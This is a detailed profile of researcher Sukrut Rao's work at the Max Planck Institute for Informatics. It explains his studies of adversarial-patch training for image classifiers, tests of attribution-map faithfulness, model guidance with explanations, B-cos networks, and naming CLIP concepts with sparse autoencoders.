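# Sukrut Rao: from adversarial robustness to interpretability research at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics

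## 2015 to 2021: studies in Hyderabad and a first doctoral paper on adversarial patches

Sukrut Rao is a computer vision researcher at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics in Saarbrücken, Germany, where he has been working towards a doctorate since 2019. In October 2026 the institute's page *Sukrut Rao (PhD Student)* still listed him as a student. Most of his papers are about finding out what a neural network computes when it handles an image, and about building networks that make this easier. The University of Cambridge's course page *Explainable Artificial Intelligence* lists one of them, a 2024 paper on naming the concepts inside a vision model. He began his doctoral work on a different problem, how to stop a small square of pixels from fooling an image classifier.

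An image classifier is a program, now almost always a neural network, that takes the pixels of a picture and returns a probability for each of a fixed set of labels, such as "cat" or "stop sign". The network learns to do this from labelled examples by adjusting its internal values, and nobody writes down the rules it ends up with. Fischer (2024) writes in *Understandable AI-reasoning through mechanistic explanations* that such decisions are often opaque because there are millions of these values. Robustness is how well a classifier keeps giving right answers when someone manipulates its input. Interpretability is how well people can find out why it gave the answer it did. A classifier can have either property without the other.

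An attribution map explains an image classifier's output with a heatmap of how much each region of the image contributed to it. In tutorial slides, Amazon Web Services (2025) describes such feature attributions as the most widely used post-hoc explanations, which a separate method produces for a finished model. A concept-based explanation estimates how much each of several patterns that a person could name, such as "striped" or "bridge", mattered to the output. Some researchers instead build inherently interpretable models, whose own computation serves as the explanation. Any explanation is useful only if it is faithful, meaning that it reflects what the model actually computed. For example, a heatmap that highlights a dog's head looks sensible but is wrong if the network relied on the grass.

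### Hyderabad

Rao studied computer science at the Indian Institute of Technology (IIT) Hyderabad from 2015 to 2019. He graduated with the President of India Gold Medal, which, according to his CV, went to the graduating student with the highest grade average; his was 9.95 out of 10. In the summer of 2017, as an intern at Bosch in Bengaluru, he worked on grading diabetic retinopathy, an eye disease, from photographs of the retina. The next summer he joined Tatsuya Harada's Machine Intelligence Laboratory at the University of Tokyo, where he and other students built a system for detecting how the objects in a picture relate to one another. The team came sixth out of 232 in the 2018 Google AI Open Images Challenge. The Honda Foundation's page *Honda Y-E-S Award in India* also lists him among the 2017 recipients of the award, which is for young engineers and scientists.

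Rao's published undergraduate research, none of it on images, included a project on vote aggregation supervised by Vineeth Balasubramanian. Vote aggregation is the task of inferring the right label for an item from the conflicting labels that several people have given it. The usual method, Dawid-Skene, alternates between two estimates. It uses a provisional set of answers to estimate how often each person picks each option when a given answer is right, then uses those error rates to recalculate the answers. Between rounds it keeps a probability for every possible answer. In *Fast Dawid-Skene*, Sinha, Rao and Balasubramanian (2018) instead commit to the single most likely answer for each item after every round. Each round takes about as much computation as before, but the answers settle in fewer rounds, and the paper reports speedups of up to 7.84 times at similar accuracy. The researchers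 had in mind websites that need a quick verdict from users' votes on whether a flagged post is harmful.

His other project was on MaxSAT, the problem of setting variables to true or false so that as many constraints as possible hold or, if the constraints have weights, so that the total weight of the broken ones is as low as possible. Finding the best setting can take far too long, so "incomplete" solvers look for a good one quickly, with no guarantee of how good it is. Rao, Ruben Martins of Carnegie Mellon University and their colleagues tried two shortcuts in *Approximation Strategies for Incomplete MaxSAT* (Joshi, Kumar and colleagues, 2018). In the first, the solver sorts the constraints by weight, splits the list into groups at the largest gaps and gives every constraint its group's average weight, which keeps the problem small when it is translated into logic. In the second, the solver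 takes the groups one at a time from the heaviest down, breaks as few constraints as it can in each, and fixes that number before moving on.

The second shortcut is greedy and can miss the best solution even with unlimited time. But it scored highest of the five solvers the group compared on 156 benchmark problems, with time limits of 10, 60 and 300 seconds. According to Rao's project page, *Open-WBO-Inc Incomplete MaxSAT Solver*, it came first in the 60-second weighted category and second in the 300-second one at the MaxSAT Evaluation 2018, a solver competition. The paper lists its authors alphabetically, so the order doesn't show who did what.

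Balasubramanian's group in Hyderabad was already working on explainability, Rao's later subject. Slides from a July 2018 talk, *Explainability in ML/DL* (2018), include Grad-CAM++, a method for computing attribution maps, among the group's papers. But Rao's paper with Balasubramanian is about crowds of annotators, and his first doctoral paper is about adversarial patches.

### Schiele's department

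In 2019 Rao moved to Saarbrücken to work under Bernt Schiele. According to the Max Planck Society's *Prof. Bernt Schiele*, Schiele received his doctorate in Grenoble in 1997, then worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, ETH Zurich and the Technical University of Darmstadt. Since 2010 he has been a director at the Max Planck Institute for Informatics and held a chair at Saarland University. He founded the institute's computer vision and machine learning department that year, and it now has five research groups. On its page *Department 2*, the department calls the robustness of vision algorithms "a notorious problem" and a major bottleneck for their use in industry.

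Rao's first project there, during the preparatory phase of his doctorate, was on a robustness problem. His co-authors were Schiele and David Stutz, also of the institute.

### Training against patches

An adversarial example, in the original sense, is a picture with changes too slight for a person to notice, computed to make a classifier get it wrong. An adversarial patch is a small, plainly visible square of pixels computed for the same purpose. Anyone can print one and stick it on a real object, which makes it the more practical threat to, say, a car that reads traffic signs. In 2020, defences against patches were still weak. Some tried to find the patch and paint over it, but other researchers had already shown that these did not work. A defence with a mathematical guarantee existed, but it gave too little protection for most practical uses, even against patches of 2×2 or 5×5 pixels.

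In *Adversarial Training against Location-Optimized Adversarial Patches*, Rao, Stutz and Schiele (2020) used adversarial training, in which the model learns from attacked inputs generated during training. It was one of the few defences against invisible changes that stronger attacks had not broken. Its known drawback was that it tended to make models worse on ordinary pictures.

The training objective sets a minimisation against a maximisation:

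$$\min_{w}\Big\{\,\mathbb{E}\big[\max_{m,\delta} L\big(f((1-m)\odot x+m\odot\delta;\,w),\,y\big)\big]+\mathbb{E}\big[L(f(x;w),\,y)\big]\Big\}$$

Here $x$ is a picture, $y$ its correct label, and $f$ the classifier with weights $w$. The patch has contents $\delta$ and a position given by the mask $m$, which is 1 where the patch lies and 0 elsewhere, so the expression inside $f$ is the picture with the patch pasted on. The loss $L$ grows as the classifier gives less probability to the correct label. The inner maximisation searches for the patch that most increases the current model's loss, and the outer minimisation then changes the weights to reduce the loss under that patch. The second term is the ordinary loss on clean pictures. In practice, each batch, the group of pictures the model processes between weight updates, contains 50 clean pictures and 50 attacked ones.

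Most earlier work had put the patch in a fixed or random place. Rao and his co-authors argued that neither is enough for a defence. A model that trains only on patches in one corner should do badly when the patch is somewhere else, and random placement covers the whole border of the picture but seldom lands where the model is weakest. So they optimised the patch's position as well as its pixels to maximise the loss. After each adjustment to the pixels, the algorithm checks whether moving the patch by two pixels would raise the loss, and moves it if so. The full version checks all four directions, and a cheaper one checks a single direction chosen at random. The patch is kept out of the central 10×10 pixels so that it cannot simply cover the object.

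They trained ResNet-20, a small standard network, on two sets of 32×32-pixel images. CIFAR10 has ten classes of everyday things such as animals and vehicles, and GTSRB has 43 classes of German traffic signs. The patches measured 8×8 pixels, or 6.25% of the image. During training, they attacked each image once, for 25 steps. The test was much harsher, with 33 attempts per image of 100 or 1,000 steps each, and a single success counted as an error. The attacked columns below give the error under the attack with the full position search, on the first 1,000 test images of CIFAR10 and 1,273 of GTSRB.

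| Training | CIFAR10, clean | CIFAR10, attacked | GTSRB, clean | GTSRB, attacked |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 9.7% | 100.0% | 2.7% | 98.8% |
| Patches of random noise | 9.1% | 99.9% | 2.0% | 79.9% |
| Adversarial patches, fixed position | 10.1% | 85.1% | 2.1% | 93.9% |
| Adversarial patches, random position | 9.1% | 63.3% | 2.1% | 16.4% |
| Position search, one direction | 8.7% | 62.8% | 2.4% | 10.4% |
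| Position search, four directions | 8.8% | 45.1% | 2.7% | 10.6% |

On CIFAR10, training with the full search reduced the error under attack from 100% to 45.1%, and on the traffic signs the faster search reduced it from 98.8% to 10.4%. Neither model's error on clean images increased. Rao and his co-authors suspect that images with patches differ so much from ordinary ones that training on them doesn't affect how the model handles ordinary images, and that it may even help slightly by discouraging overfitting. The first claim seems safe, but there is less evidence for the second. The improvement on CIFAR10 is under one percentage point, and training with patches of plain noise produces most of it. On GTSRB, the four-direction model has exactly the same clean error as the normal one.

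The traffic sign results show most clearly that a patch's position matters. A normally trained model made errors on 12.5% of the signs when the patch sat at one fixed point near the top left corner, and on 95.4% when an attacker could try random positions. Training on patches at that fixed point cut the error there to 3.0%, but the error for randomly placed patches was still 85.6%, higher than the 69.2% after training on random noise.

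Checking four directions for a better patch position takes five runs of the network per step, while random placement takes one. Rao and colleagues therefore repeated the training with 50 runs per attack for every method. On CIFAR10, random placement now did far better than the full four-direction search, with an error of 35.7% against 56.5%. It also beat the 45.1% in the table, although that model had been trained with two and a half times as many runs per attack (25 steps of five runs each). The most robust CIFAR10 model in the paper was therefore trained with random placement, using the runs for more steps of refining the patch's contents. On GTSRB, the one-direction search kept its lead with 50 runs, at 10.4% against 20.0% for random placement and 23.2% for the full search. Rao and colleagues attributed the CIFAR10 result to their greedy search and expected a more efficient one to scale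 better.

They also tried their attack on an existing defence that filters each picture with a sparse Fourier transform to remove the patch. The better of its two versions still had an error of 90.6% on CIFAR10. Their own training was effective against universal patches, which have to work on every picture and are more likely outside a laboratory. In one test, it reduced the error from 74.8% to 9.1%.

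None of these figures is an upper limit, because an attacker with more computing time does better. In the paper's tests, with three attempts per picture, the CIFAR10 model trained on randomly placed patches had an error of 18.1% when each attempt ran for 100 steps and 57.2% when it ran for 1,000. Any defence supported only by the failure of particular attacks has this weakness. Lyu, Lin and colleagues (2025), in *CertMask*, accordingly class the paper with the "empirical" defences, as opposed to certified ones, which come with a proof that no patch up to a given size can change the answer. Certified defences have since improved considerably. Lyu and colleagues reach 96.4% certified accuracy on CIFAR10 for patches covering 2.4% of the picture, although Zhou, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *MRCert*, still report only 35.1% on ImageNet photographs that already carry a patch. The CIFAR10 result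 is not directly comparable with Rao's, since the patches are smaller and the network is much larger and had already trained on ImageNet.

Rao presented the patch paper at a workshop of the European Conference on Computer Vision in 2020. Rao's CV lists no publications for 2021. The next entry, a 2022 paper with Moritz Böhle and Schiele, is about attribution maps, and the CV gives no reason for the change of subject.

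## 2022 to 2023: testing attribution maps and training with them

Moritz Böhle, Rao's co-author on the 2022 paper, was also a doctoral student of Schiele's, and the two published six papers together between 2022 and 2024. Böhle's website lists a bachelor's degree in physics and a master's in computational neuroscience, both from Berlin, and a second adviser, Mario Fritz. His doctoral work was mainly on inherently interpretable networks, including the B-cos network, which Rao has used in several papers since. The Max Planck Institute for Informatics' page *Moritz Böhle (PhD Student)* dates his thesis to 2024. He then joined Kyutai, a French AI laboratory, where he worked with Royer and colleagues on more efficient ways of feeding images and video to language models (*CASA*, 2025).

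### B-cos networks

An ordinary artificial neuron multiplies each of its inputs by a weight and adds up the products. The result depends on the angle between the input and the weights, both treated as vectors, but also on how large the weights are. A neuron can therefore respond strongly to an input that looks little like its weights. Böhle, Fritz and Schiele (2022), in *B-cos Networks*, replaced this sum with

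$$\text{B-cos}(x;w)=|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}\;\hat{w}^{\top}x$$

where $x$ is the input, $w$ the weights, $\hat{w}$ the weights scaled to length 1, and $B$ a number that the designer chooses. With $B=1$ it is the ordinary sum with scaled weights. With $B=2$, an input at 60 degrees to the weights (a cosine of 0.5) produces a quarter of the largest possible output instead of half. A neuron reaches that largest output, which is the length of $x$, only when its weights point in the same direction as the input. Since training rewards high scores for the correct class, it pushes the weights in every layer towards patterns that are typical of that class.

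For any particular input, the factor $|\cos(x,w)|^{B-1}$ is just a number. Multiplying each row of a layer's scaled weight matrix by its own number gives a plain matrix $\widetilde{W}_j(a_j)$, where $a_j$ is whatever enters layer $j$. The whole network is then

$$f(x)=\widetilde{W}_L(a_L)\cdots\widetilde{W}_2(a_2)\,\widetilde{W}_1(x)\,x=W(x)\,x$$

because a product of matrices is itself a matrix. The score for class $c$ is the sum of the terms $W(x)_{c,i}\,x_i$, one for each input value $i$, and these terms are the pixel contributions. They add up exactly to the score because the layers have no bias terms, the constants that an ordinary layer adds to its output. With bias terms, part of the score would belong to no pixel. Böhle and colleagues also removed batch normalisation, a step that recentres and rescales the values between layers to make training more stable.

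Böhle and colleagues point out that many ordinary networks also reduce to a linear map for each input, but people can rarely interpret that map. In a B-cos network, the pressure on the weights to align with the input makes the rows of $W(x)$ look like the objects in the image. Because $W(x)$ changes with the image, a pixel's contribution to the exact sum is not the amount by which blanking out that pixel would lower the score.

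Making the networks interpretable had modest drawbacks. On ImageNet, a standard collection of labelled photographs, the B-cos versions of four well-known networks ranged from 0.6 percentage points more accurate than the originals to 1.9 points less accurate. They took up to 60% longer to train and run.

### Checking a heatmap without an answer key

When a heatmap highlights an unexpected part of a picture, either the network used that part or the attribution method is wrong, and nobody has a correct map to compare it with. Some researchers check how much of the heatmap falls inside a hand-drawn box around the object. This assumes the network uses only the object, but networks often use the surroundings too.

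Böhle, Fritz and Schiele had used a different test in 2021, the grid pointing game or GridPG. The researcher puts several pictures of different classes together in a grid, asks for a heatmap for one of the classes, and measures how much of it falls on the right picture. If $a_j$ is the total positive attribution in cell $j$ of a grid with $k$ cells, and the right picture is in cell $i$, the localisation score is

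$$\text{score}=\frac{a_i}{a_1+a_2+\cdots+a_k}$$

If the four cells of a 2×2 grid receive positive attributions of 6, 2, 1 and 1, and the first cell contains the class in question, the score is 6/10, or 0.6. A method that spread its attribution evenly would score 0.25.

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2022), in *Towards Better Understanding Attribution Methods*, pointed out that the correct answers are uncertain even in this test. They used only pictures that the network classified with at least 99% confidence, to make it unlikely that one cell contained evidence for another's class. But the network still processes the whole grid, so if two cells show dogs of different breeds, the second dog may raise the score for the first one's breed. A heatmap that highlights both dogs could then be faithful.

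Their solution, DiFull, has the network process each picture separately and gives each its own copy of the final classification stage. A picture in one cell then cannot affect the score for another, so any attribution outside the cell being scored must be wrong. Rao and his co-authors also put two pictures of the same class in opposite corners. A method that highlights everything typical of a class, whether or not the network used it, will highlight both. In DiPart, a less artificial variant, neighbouring pictures can still have some influence on each other where the regions the network processes overlap. It gave very similar results.

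The researchers compared eleven methods, of which three matter most here:

- Input×Gradient multiplies each input value by the gradient, meaning how fast the class score changes as that value changes.
- Integrated Gradients averages the gradient along a straight path from a neutral baseline image to the actual picture before multiplying.
- Grad-CAM works on the feature maps inside the network, each of which records where in the picture some pattern occurs. It gives every feature map a single weight, the average of its gradients, and adds up the weighted maps.

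People normally apply Grad-CAM to the last convolutional layer, the last one that retains spatial information. It then explains only the short final stage of the network, while the two gradient methods usually explain everything back to the pixels. ML-Att, the paper's second proposal, compares all methods at the same layers. It treats the first part of the network as preprocessing and applies each method only to the rest.

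The third proposal, AggAtt, replaces hand-picked example heatmaps. It sorts all of a method's maps for one grid position by localisation score, divides them into six groups from the best 2% to the worst 2%, and shows the average map of each group. The groups at both ends are narrow because the methods behaved consistently on most pictures and differed mainly in their best and worst cases.

### What the tests found

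Rao and his co-authors ran 2,000 attributions per method in each test, on two standard networks, VGG11 and ResNet18. At the pixel level, the gradient methods did little better on the grid test than spreading attribution evenly across the grid would. At the last convolutional layer, Integrated Gradients and Input×Gradient did about as well as Grad-CAM, while Grad-CAM did very badly at early layers. Most of its apparent advantage had come from the layer where people usually apply it. But RISE, which blanks out random parts of the picture and measures how the score changes, localised poorly at every layer.

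DiFull produced a different ranking. Grad-CAM highlighted both pictures of the repeated class, although only one of them could affect the score. This happened because its averaging step gives each feature map a single weight, so the method assigns credit wherever the map is active, including in a disconnected cell. Layer-CAM, a relative of Grad-CAM that skips the averaging, did not have this problem. The gradient methods scored almost perfectly, but this is weak evidence in their favour because the gradient for a disconnected pixel is zero by definition. In the ordinary grid test, the same methods produced mostly noise at the pixel level.

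Some of that noise was easy to remove by blurring the pixel-level maps, which lets nearby positive and negative values cancel out. After a blur with a 257-pixel window, Integrated Gradients at the pixel level scored higher than Grad-CAM at the last layer on VGG11. The rank correlation between the two methods' scores also rose from 0.34 to 0.80, meaning that both tended to score poorly on the same pictures. But the window is wider than a 224-pixel grid cell, so a map blurred this much can show which picture mattered and not much about which part of it.

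The blur improved Integrated Gradients on both VGG11 and ResNet18, but it improved Input×Gradient only on VGG11. Rao and colleagues suspected that the cause was batch normalisation, which only ResNet18 uses. Batch normalisation recentres values around zero, which makes their signs close to random, and the sign determines whether a contribution counts for or against a class. To test this, they added batch normalisation to VGG11, and the blur stopped helping Input×Gradient there too.

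Rao and colleagues acknowledge that DiFull identifies attributions that must be wrong but cannot show whether those inside the right cell are correct. A method that always highlighted a random patch of the right cell would get a perfect score.

### The longer study and later uses of the tests

Rao, Böhle and Schiele (2023) extended the earlier work with *Better Understanding Differences in Attribution Methods via Systematic Evaluations*, which a journal published in 2024. They tested seven networks, some much deeper than before, at every layer and found the same trends. They also added layer-wise relevance propagation (LRP), a family of methods that pass the class score backwards through the network, dividing it among each layer's inputs by fixed rules.

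One version of LRP beat every other method on the grid test, at all depths. The result depended heavily on a setting that controls how much extra weight positive contributions receive. At low values, the maps localised poorly, particularly at the pixel level. Rao and colleagues think the high-scoring versions do well because they largely ignore negative contributions in the middle of the network, which leaves part of its computation out of the explanation. They also showed that rewriting a network in an equivalent form can make LRP give high attributions to pixels with no influence on the score. A map can therefore score well on localisation and still be unfaithful, and they describe passing DiFull as necessary but not sufficient for a good method.

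Gairola, Böhle and colleagues (2025), in *How to Probe*, demonstrated a related problem with the grid test. They added the same vector to the weights of every class in a network's last layer. This shifts all the class scores by the same amount and leaves the predicted probabilities unchanged, but LRP maps for the two versions scored 65.7% and 11.9%. Ordinary training doesn't favour either version, so a poor score can be an accident of training. The maps improved when the researchers trained the last layer with a loss computed separately for each class, which penalises such a shift.

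Outside the institute, Yang, Akhtar and colleagues (2024), in *Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attribution Methods*, objected that DiFull and DiPart take their correct answers from training annotations, which supply only part of the truth. This describes DiFull poorly, because it uses cut connections, not labels, to establish which attributions are certainly wrong. But the conclusion that the correct answers are only partial matches a limit Rao and his co-authors had already stated. Yang and colleagues instead train a network to react to a planted trigger pattern, so that they know in advance which pixels should matter.

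Later papers still use the grid test. *DCBM* (2024) uses it with Grad-CAM to check whether the concepts behind a classifier's decision can be traced to the right picture. *DAVE* (2026) applies it to vision transformers, a newer type of network that Rao and colleagues had left for future work, and includes B-cos models among the baselines. *Playing the network backward* (2026) also supports the argument for comparing methods under the same conditions. It uses a different test, which checks whether a map's highest point falls on the object, and the leading methods' scores are closer together when all the maps have the same resolution.

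### Using heatmaps to train a network

A faithful heatmap can show that a network is right for a bad reason, such as recognising bicycles partly by the people near them. Model guidance tries to correct this during training by also rewarding the network when its attributions fall on regions marked by human annotators. Others had proposed the idea but had mostly tested it on simple or synthetic data. *Studying How to Efficiently and Effectively Guide Models with Explanations* (2023) compared variants of model guidance on two large photograph collections, PASCAL VOC 2007 and MS COCO 2014. Rao and Böhle shared first authorship, and their co-authors were Amin Parchami-Araghi and Schiele.

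The training loss has two parts:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{class}}+\lambda\,\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}$$

The first penalises wrong labels and the second penalises attributions in the wrong place, with $\lambda$ setting the balance between them. For the second part the paper proposes the Energy loss, which is the share of positive attribution inside the object's bounding box with a minus sign in front:

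$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{loc}}=-\frac{\sum_{p}M(p)\,A^+(p)}{\sum_{p}A^+(p)}$$

Here $A^+(p)$ is the positive attribution at pixel $p$, and $M(p)$ is 1 inside the box and 0 outside. The fraction is the localisation score from the grid test, with a box in place of a grid cell. Researchers already used it to evaluate attribution methods, under the name energy pointing game (EPG). It works as a training loss because it changes smoothly with the network's weights, provided the attributions do too. Rao and colleagues had to reimplement the explanations for B-cos networks to meet this condition.

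A bounding box is a crude annotation that usually includes some background. The L1 loss, an older alternative, pushes the network to fill the whole box evenly, background included. The Energy loss lets the attribution fall anywhere in the box, so an oversized box gives the network slightly more freedom but doesn't push it to use the extra area. When the researchers enlarged the training boxes by up to 50%, the results with the Energy loss hardly changed, while those with the L1 loss became markedly worse.

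Networks trained with the Energy loss had the best EPG scores, as expected, because the loss optimizes what EPG measures. A more informative check used exact object outlines, which are available for some of the VOC test images. Within the boxes, the Energy loss put more of the attribution on the object itself than the L1 loss did. Guidance also worked with few annotations. With boxes on only 25 VOC images, 1% of the training set, the EPG score rose by up to 23 percentage points, while the F1 score, a measure of classification accuracy, fell by 0.3 points.

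Larger gains in localisation usually came with larger losses in accuracy. The test photographs resemble the training ones, so if people often appear next to bicycles in both, a network that ignores the people loses useful evidence that a bicycle is present. Rao and colleagues did find exceptions, including one type of network whose EPG score rose by 7.2 points and F1 score by 1.4.

### Waterbirds-100

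Guidance should be more useful when the surroundings become misleading. Waterbirds-100, a synthetic dataset for telling landbirds from waterbirds, was built to create that situation. In the training pictures, every landbird is on land and every waterbird is on water, so a network can classify them perfectly from the background alone. In the test pictures, each kind of bird is equally likely to appear on land or water. The dataset also helps test whether guidance changes what the network relies on or only improves the heatmaps. A network that still relies on the background will do poorly on landbirds on water and waterbirds on land.

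The researchers gave the networks bounding boxes for a random 1% of the training images. The table shows test accuracy for a B-cos network guided at the pixel level and an ordinary ResNet-50 guided at its last convolutional layer.

| Network and training | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| B-cos, no guidance | 99.4% | 37.2% | 43.4% | 96.5% | 68.7% |
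| B-cos, L1 loss | 99.3% | 37.0% | 51.1% | 97.2% | 69.5% |
| B-cos, Energy loss | 99.2% | 40.4% | 56.1% | 96.6% | 71.2% |
| ResNet-50, no guidance | 99.4% | 39.6% | 53.7% | 97.7% | 70.8% |
| ResNet-50, Energy loss | 99.5% | 56.1% | 60.7% | 97.0% | 78.1% |

The paper's headline result is for the B-cos network with the Energy loss. Guidance raised its overall accuracy from 68.7% to 71.2%, and its accuracy on waterbirds on land, which the paper calls the worst group, from 43.4% to 56.1%. But the network did worse on landbirds on water, where guidance raised its accuracy only from 37.2% to 40.4%. Guessing between the two answers would give 50%, so the guided network was still mostly misled by the water.

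The ordinary ResNet-50 improved more, gaining 16.5 points on landbirds on water and 7.3 overall, though its results varied considerably between runs. The choice of layer mattered. Guiding the same network at the pixel level with the Energy loss lowered its accuracy on waterbirds on land from 53.7% to 47.9%. On the VOC and COCO photographs, ordinary networks also responded poorly to pixel-level guidance on one measure of localisation. Rao and colleagues put this down to noise in the pixel-level maps.

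## 2024: naming the concepts inside CLIP and converting trained networks

An attribution map shows which parts of a picture influenced a network's output, but not which features the network detected there. If the map highlights a bird's head, the network may have responded to the beak, the colour of the feathers or just the outline. In 2024 Rao and his co-authors published a method that describes in words the features a network detects. That year he also worked on converting ordinary trained networks into B-cos networks, and on training small networks to reproduce the attribution maps of larger ones.

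According to his CV, Rao became an associated member of Neuroexplicit Models of Language, Vision, and Action, a research training group in Saarbrücken, in July 2023. "Neuroexplicit" models combine neural networks with explicit components, such as a list of named concepts. The German Research Foundation funds the group, and the grant paid for part of the work on concepts and on B-cos networks.

### Finding concepts before naming them

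A concept bottleneck model classifies an image by scoring it for each of a list of named concepts, then predicting the label from those scores alone. The label usually comes from a linear classifier, which multiplies each score by a weight and adds up the results, so people can see which concepts determined the label. The first such models needed training images that people had labelled with every concept. Later models used a language model such as GPT-3 to generate concepts for each class, and CLIP to detect them.

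CLIP, which OpenAI released in 2021, has one encoder that turns images into vectors and another that does the same for text. Training on captioned pictures moves each image's vector closer to its caption's vector. One can check a photograph for stripes by comparing its vector with that of the word "striped", usually using cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point in the same direction.

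But CLIP may not be able to detect every concept on someone else's list, and some of the concepts are not even visible. For example, in *Learning Concept Bottleneck Models from Mechanistic Explanations* (2026), De Santis, Tong and colleagues found "warm to the touch" among the concepts that a language model had suggested for photographs of skin lesions.

In *Discover-then-Name*, Rao, Mahajan and colleagues (2024) reversed the order by first looking for the concepts that CLIP's image encoder already represents, then naming them, and then training a classifier. Rao shared first authorship with Sweta Mahajan, another doctoral researcher in Schiele's department, and they presented the paper at the European Conference on Computer Vision.

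The individual numbers in a CLIP vector are hard to interpret, because one number may respond to several unrelated things. A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites the vector as a sum of a few items from a much larger dictionary. Researchers at Anthropic had shown in 2023 that this makes the inside of a language model easier to read. For a CLIP vector $a$, the SAE computes

$$\text{SAE}(a)=W_D^{\top}\,\phi(W_E^{\top}a)$$

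and training minimises

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SAE}}(a)=\|\text{SAE}(a)-a\|_2^2+\lambda_1\,\|\phi(W_E^{\top}a)\|_1$$

The encoder weights $W_E$ turn the vector into a longer list of numbers, and $\phi$ replaces the negative ones with zero. The resulting numbers are the strengths of the SAE's units. The decoder weights $W_D$ contain one dictionary vector per unit. The SAE multiplies each dictionary vector by its unit's strength and adds the results to rebuild $a$. The first term of the loss penalises the difference between the rebuilt vector and the original. The second, the L1 penalty, is the sum of all the strengths, so lowering the loss favours rebuilding the vector from few units. $\lambda_1$ sets the weight of this penalty relative to the first term. For the ResNet-50 version of CLIP, the vector has 1,024 numbers and the SAE has 8,192 units. The researchers trained the SAE without labels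 on CC3M, a collection of about three million web images.

To name unit $c$, they compared its dictionary vector $p_c$ with CLIP's text vector $\mathcal{T}(v)$ for each word $v$ in a vocabulary $\mathcal{V}$ of the 20,000 most frequent English words, and took the closest:

$$s_c=\arg\max_{v\in\mathcal{V}}\;\cos\big(p_c,\mathcal{T}(v)\big)$$

The paper prints "arg min" here, which would pick the least similar word, but its text makes clear that the rule should pick the most similar one. *A Geometric Unification of Concept Learning with Concept Cones* (2025) restates the rule with a maximum. If only one unit is active, the SAE's output is that unit's dictionary vector times the unit's strength, so the vector should point to where CLIP would place an image containing only that concept. The rule looks for the most similar word because CLIP places images near the words that describe them.

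The last step is to train a linear classifier on the strengths, with another L1 penalty to keep most of its weights near zero. Only this classifier needs retraining for a new task.

In the paper's main example, CLIP turns a photograph of a ball pit into a vector, and the SAE assigns high strengths to the concepts "colorful", "spheres" and "fence". The classifier multiplies these strengths by its weights for each class, and "ball pit" gets the highest total. Other explanations are less direct. "Alps" and "everest" count towards "glacier". "Toaster" counts towards "junkyard", which the researchers attribute to the corroded surfaces in the picture.

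### Accuracy and the quality of the names

The table gives test accuracy with the ResNet-50 version of CLIP. The linear probe is a linear classifier applied directly to the CLIP vector, without concepts. LF-CBM, LaBo and CDM are earlier bottlenecks that choose their concepts for each task, and DN-CBM is the new method.

| Model | ImageNet | Places365 | CIFAR10 | CIFAR100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | 73.3% | 53.4% | 88.7% | 70.3% |
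| LF-CBM | 67.5% | 49.0% | 86.4% | 65.1% |
| LaBo | 68.9% | – | 87.9% | 69.1% |
| CDM | 72.2% | 52.7% | 86.5% | 67.6% |
| DN-CBM | 72.9% | 53.5% | 87.6% | 67.5% |

DN-CBM was the best of the bottleneck models on ImageNet and on Places365, a dataset of scenes, but not on either CIFAR dataset. With two larger versions of CLIP, it led in six of eight comparisons. These are good results for a method that uses the same concepts for every task, but they are little evidence that the concepts are named correctly. The SAE learns to preserve the CLIP vector, so a classifier on its 8,192 units should do about as well as one on the vector itself, even if every name were wrong.

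Rao and colleagues tested the names with a small user study. They randomly picked 15 units: five whose names fitted their dictionary vectors well, five moderately and five badly. For each unit, 22 respondents saw the twelve pictures that activated it most and rated whether the pictures had something in common and whether the name described what they shared. For comparison, the study included nine of CLIP's own neurons, named by an existing method. The SAE's units scored clearly better than the neurons. But the units with badly fitting names often had no consistent meaning, and the 2,000 worst-fitting units make up about a quarter of the SAE.

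Some units get bad names because the vocabulary lacks the right term. Two units were both named "bridges", although one responded to arch bridges and the other to suspension bridges. When the researchers added those two terms to the vocabulary, each unit got the right one. When they instead removed the word "bridges", the units were named "prague" and "lisbon", cities with a well-known arch bridge and suspension bridge respectively.

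They also compared the detected concepts with human labels on a dataset of scenes. The overlap was 18.3%, lower than the 22.0% from directly comparing each image's CLIP vector with the label words.

### Editing a classifier by hand

Named concepts let a person correct a classifier without retraining it. Rao and colleagues tried this on Waterbirds-100, where the background reveals the class in the training images but not in the test images. They trained a DN-CBM and kept only the five largest weights for each class. For landbirds, these were the weights on the concepts "sparrow", "parrot", "crow", "forest" and "clic", and for waterbirds, "gull", "ducks", "landing", "beach" and "canoeing". They then deleted the five concepts that don't name birds.

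| Concepts kept | Landbird on land | Landbird on water | Waterbird on land | Waterbird on water | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All ten | 98.6% | 71.3% | 57.5% | 93.3% | 82.8% |
| Birds only | 96.8% | 86.6% | 71.3% | 91.4% | 89.4% |
| All except birds | 95.0% | 28.5% | 28.8% | 85.8% | 60.8% |

The gain of 6.6 points is similar to the gain from model guidance on an ordinary ResNet-50, but this method didn't require anyone to draw boxes. The final accuracies aren't comparable because CLIP started from a much higher level. The edit also required knowing that the background was the problem. The name "clic" doesn't explain what its unit detects, so the researchers removed that unit only because the word doesn't name a bird.

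### Later criticism

In *Interpreting CLIP with Hierarchical Sparse Autoencoders* (2025), Zaigrajew, Baniecki and Biecek used the same naming method and pointed out that it gives every unit a name, however poor the best match. They added three checks. The similarity had to exceed 0.42, the best word had to fit at least twice as well as the second best, and each unit could keep only one word. In SAEs of the kind Rao had used, between 8 and 97 of 6,144 units passed all three. This probably understates how many units are meaningful, because the vocabulary contained near-duplicates such as "blue", "blau" and "bleu", and a unit for blue would fail the second check. Zaigrajew and colleagues say that the vocabulary rules out firm conclusions.

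Two papers from 2026 question the assumption that a text vector will identify the right image unit. In CLIP-like models, image and text vectors tend to lie in separate regions, even when they match. An SAE may then learn some units for images and others for text. *Decomposing multimodal embedding spaces with group-sparse autoencoders* (2026) tested this on a classifier for blonde hair. An SAE trained to use the same units for both kinds of input was much more successful at identifying the concepts behind the classifier's decisions than a standard SAE. *Steering dense music retrieval with open-vocabulary concept discovery* (2026) makes the same point about models that link text and audio, and adds that a concept may be spread over several units, in which case it would be wrong to name any single unit after it.

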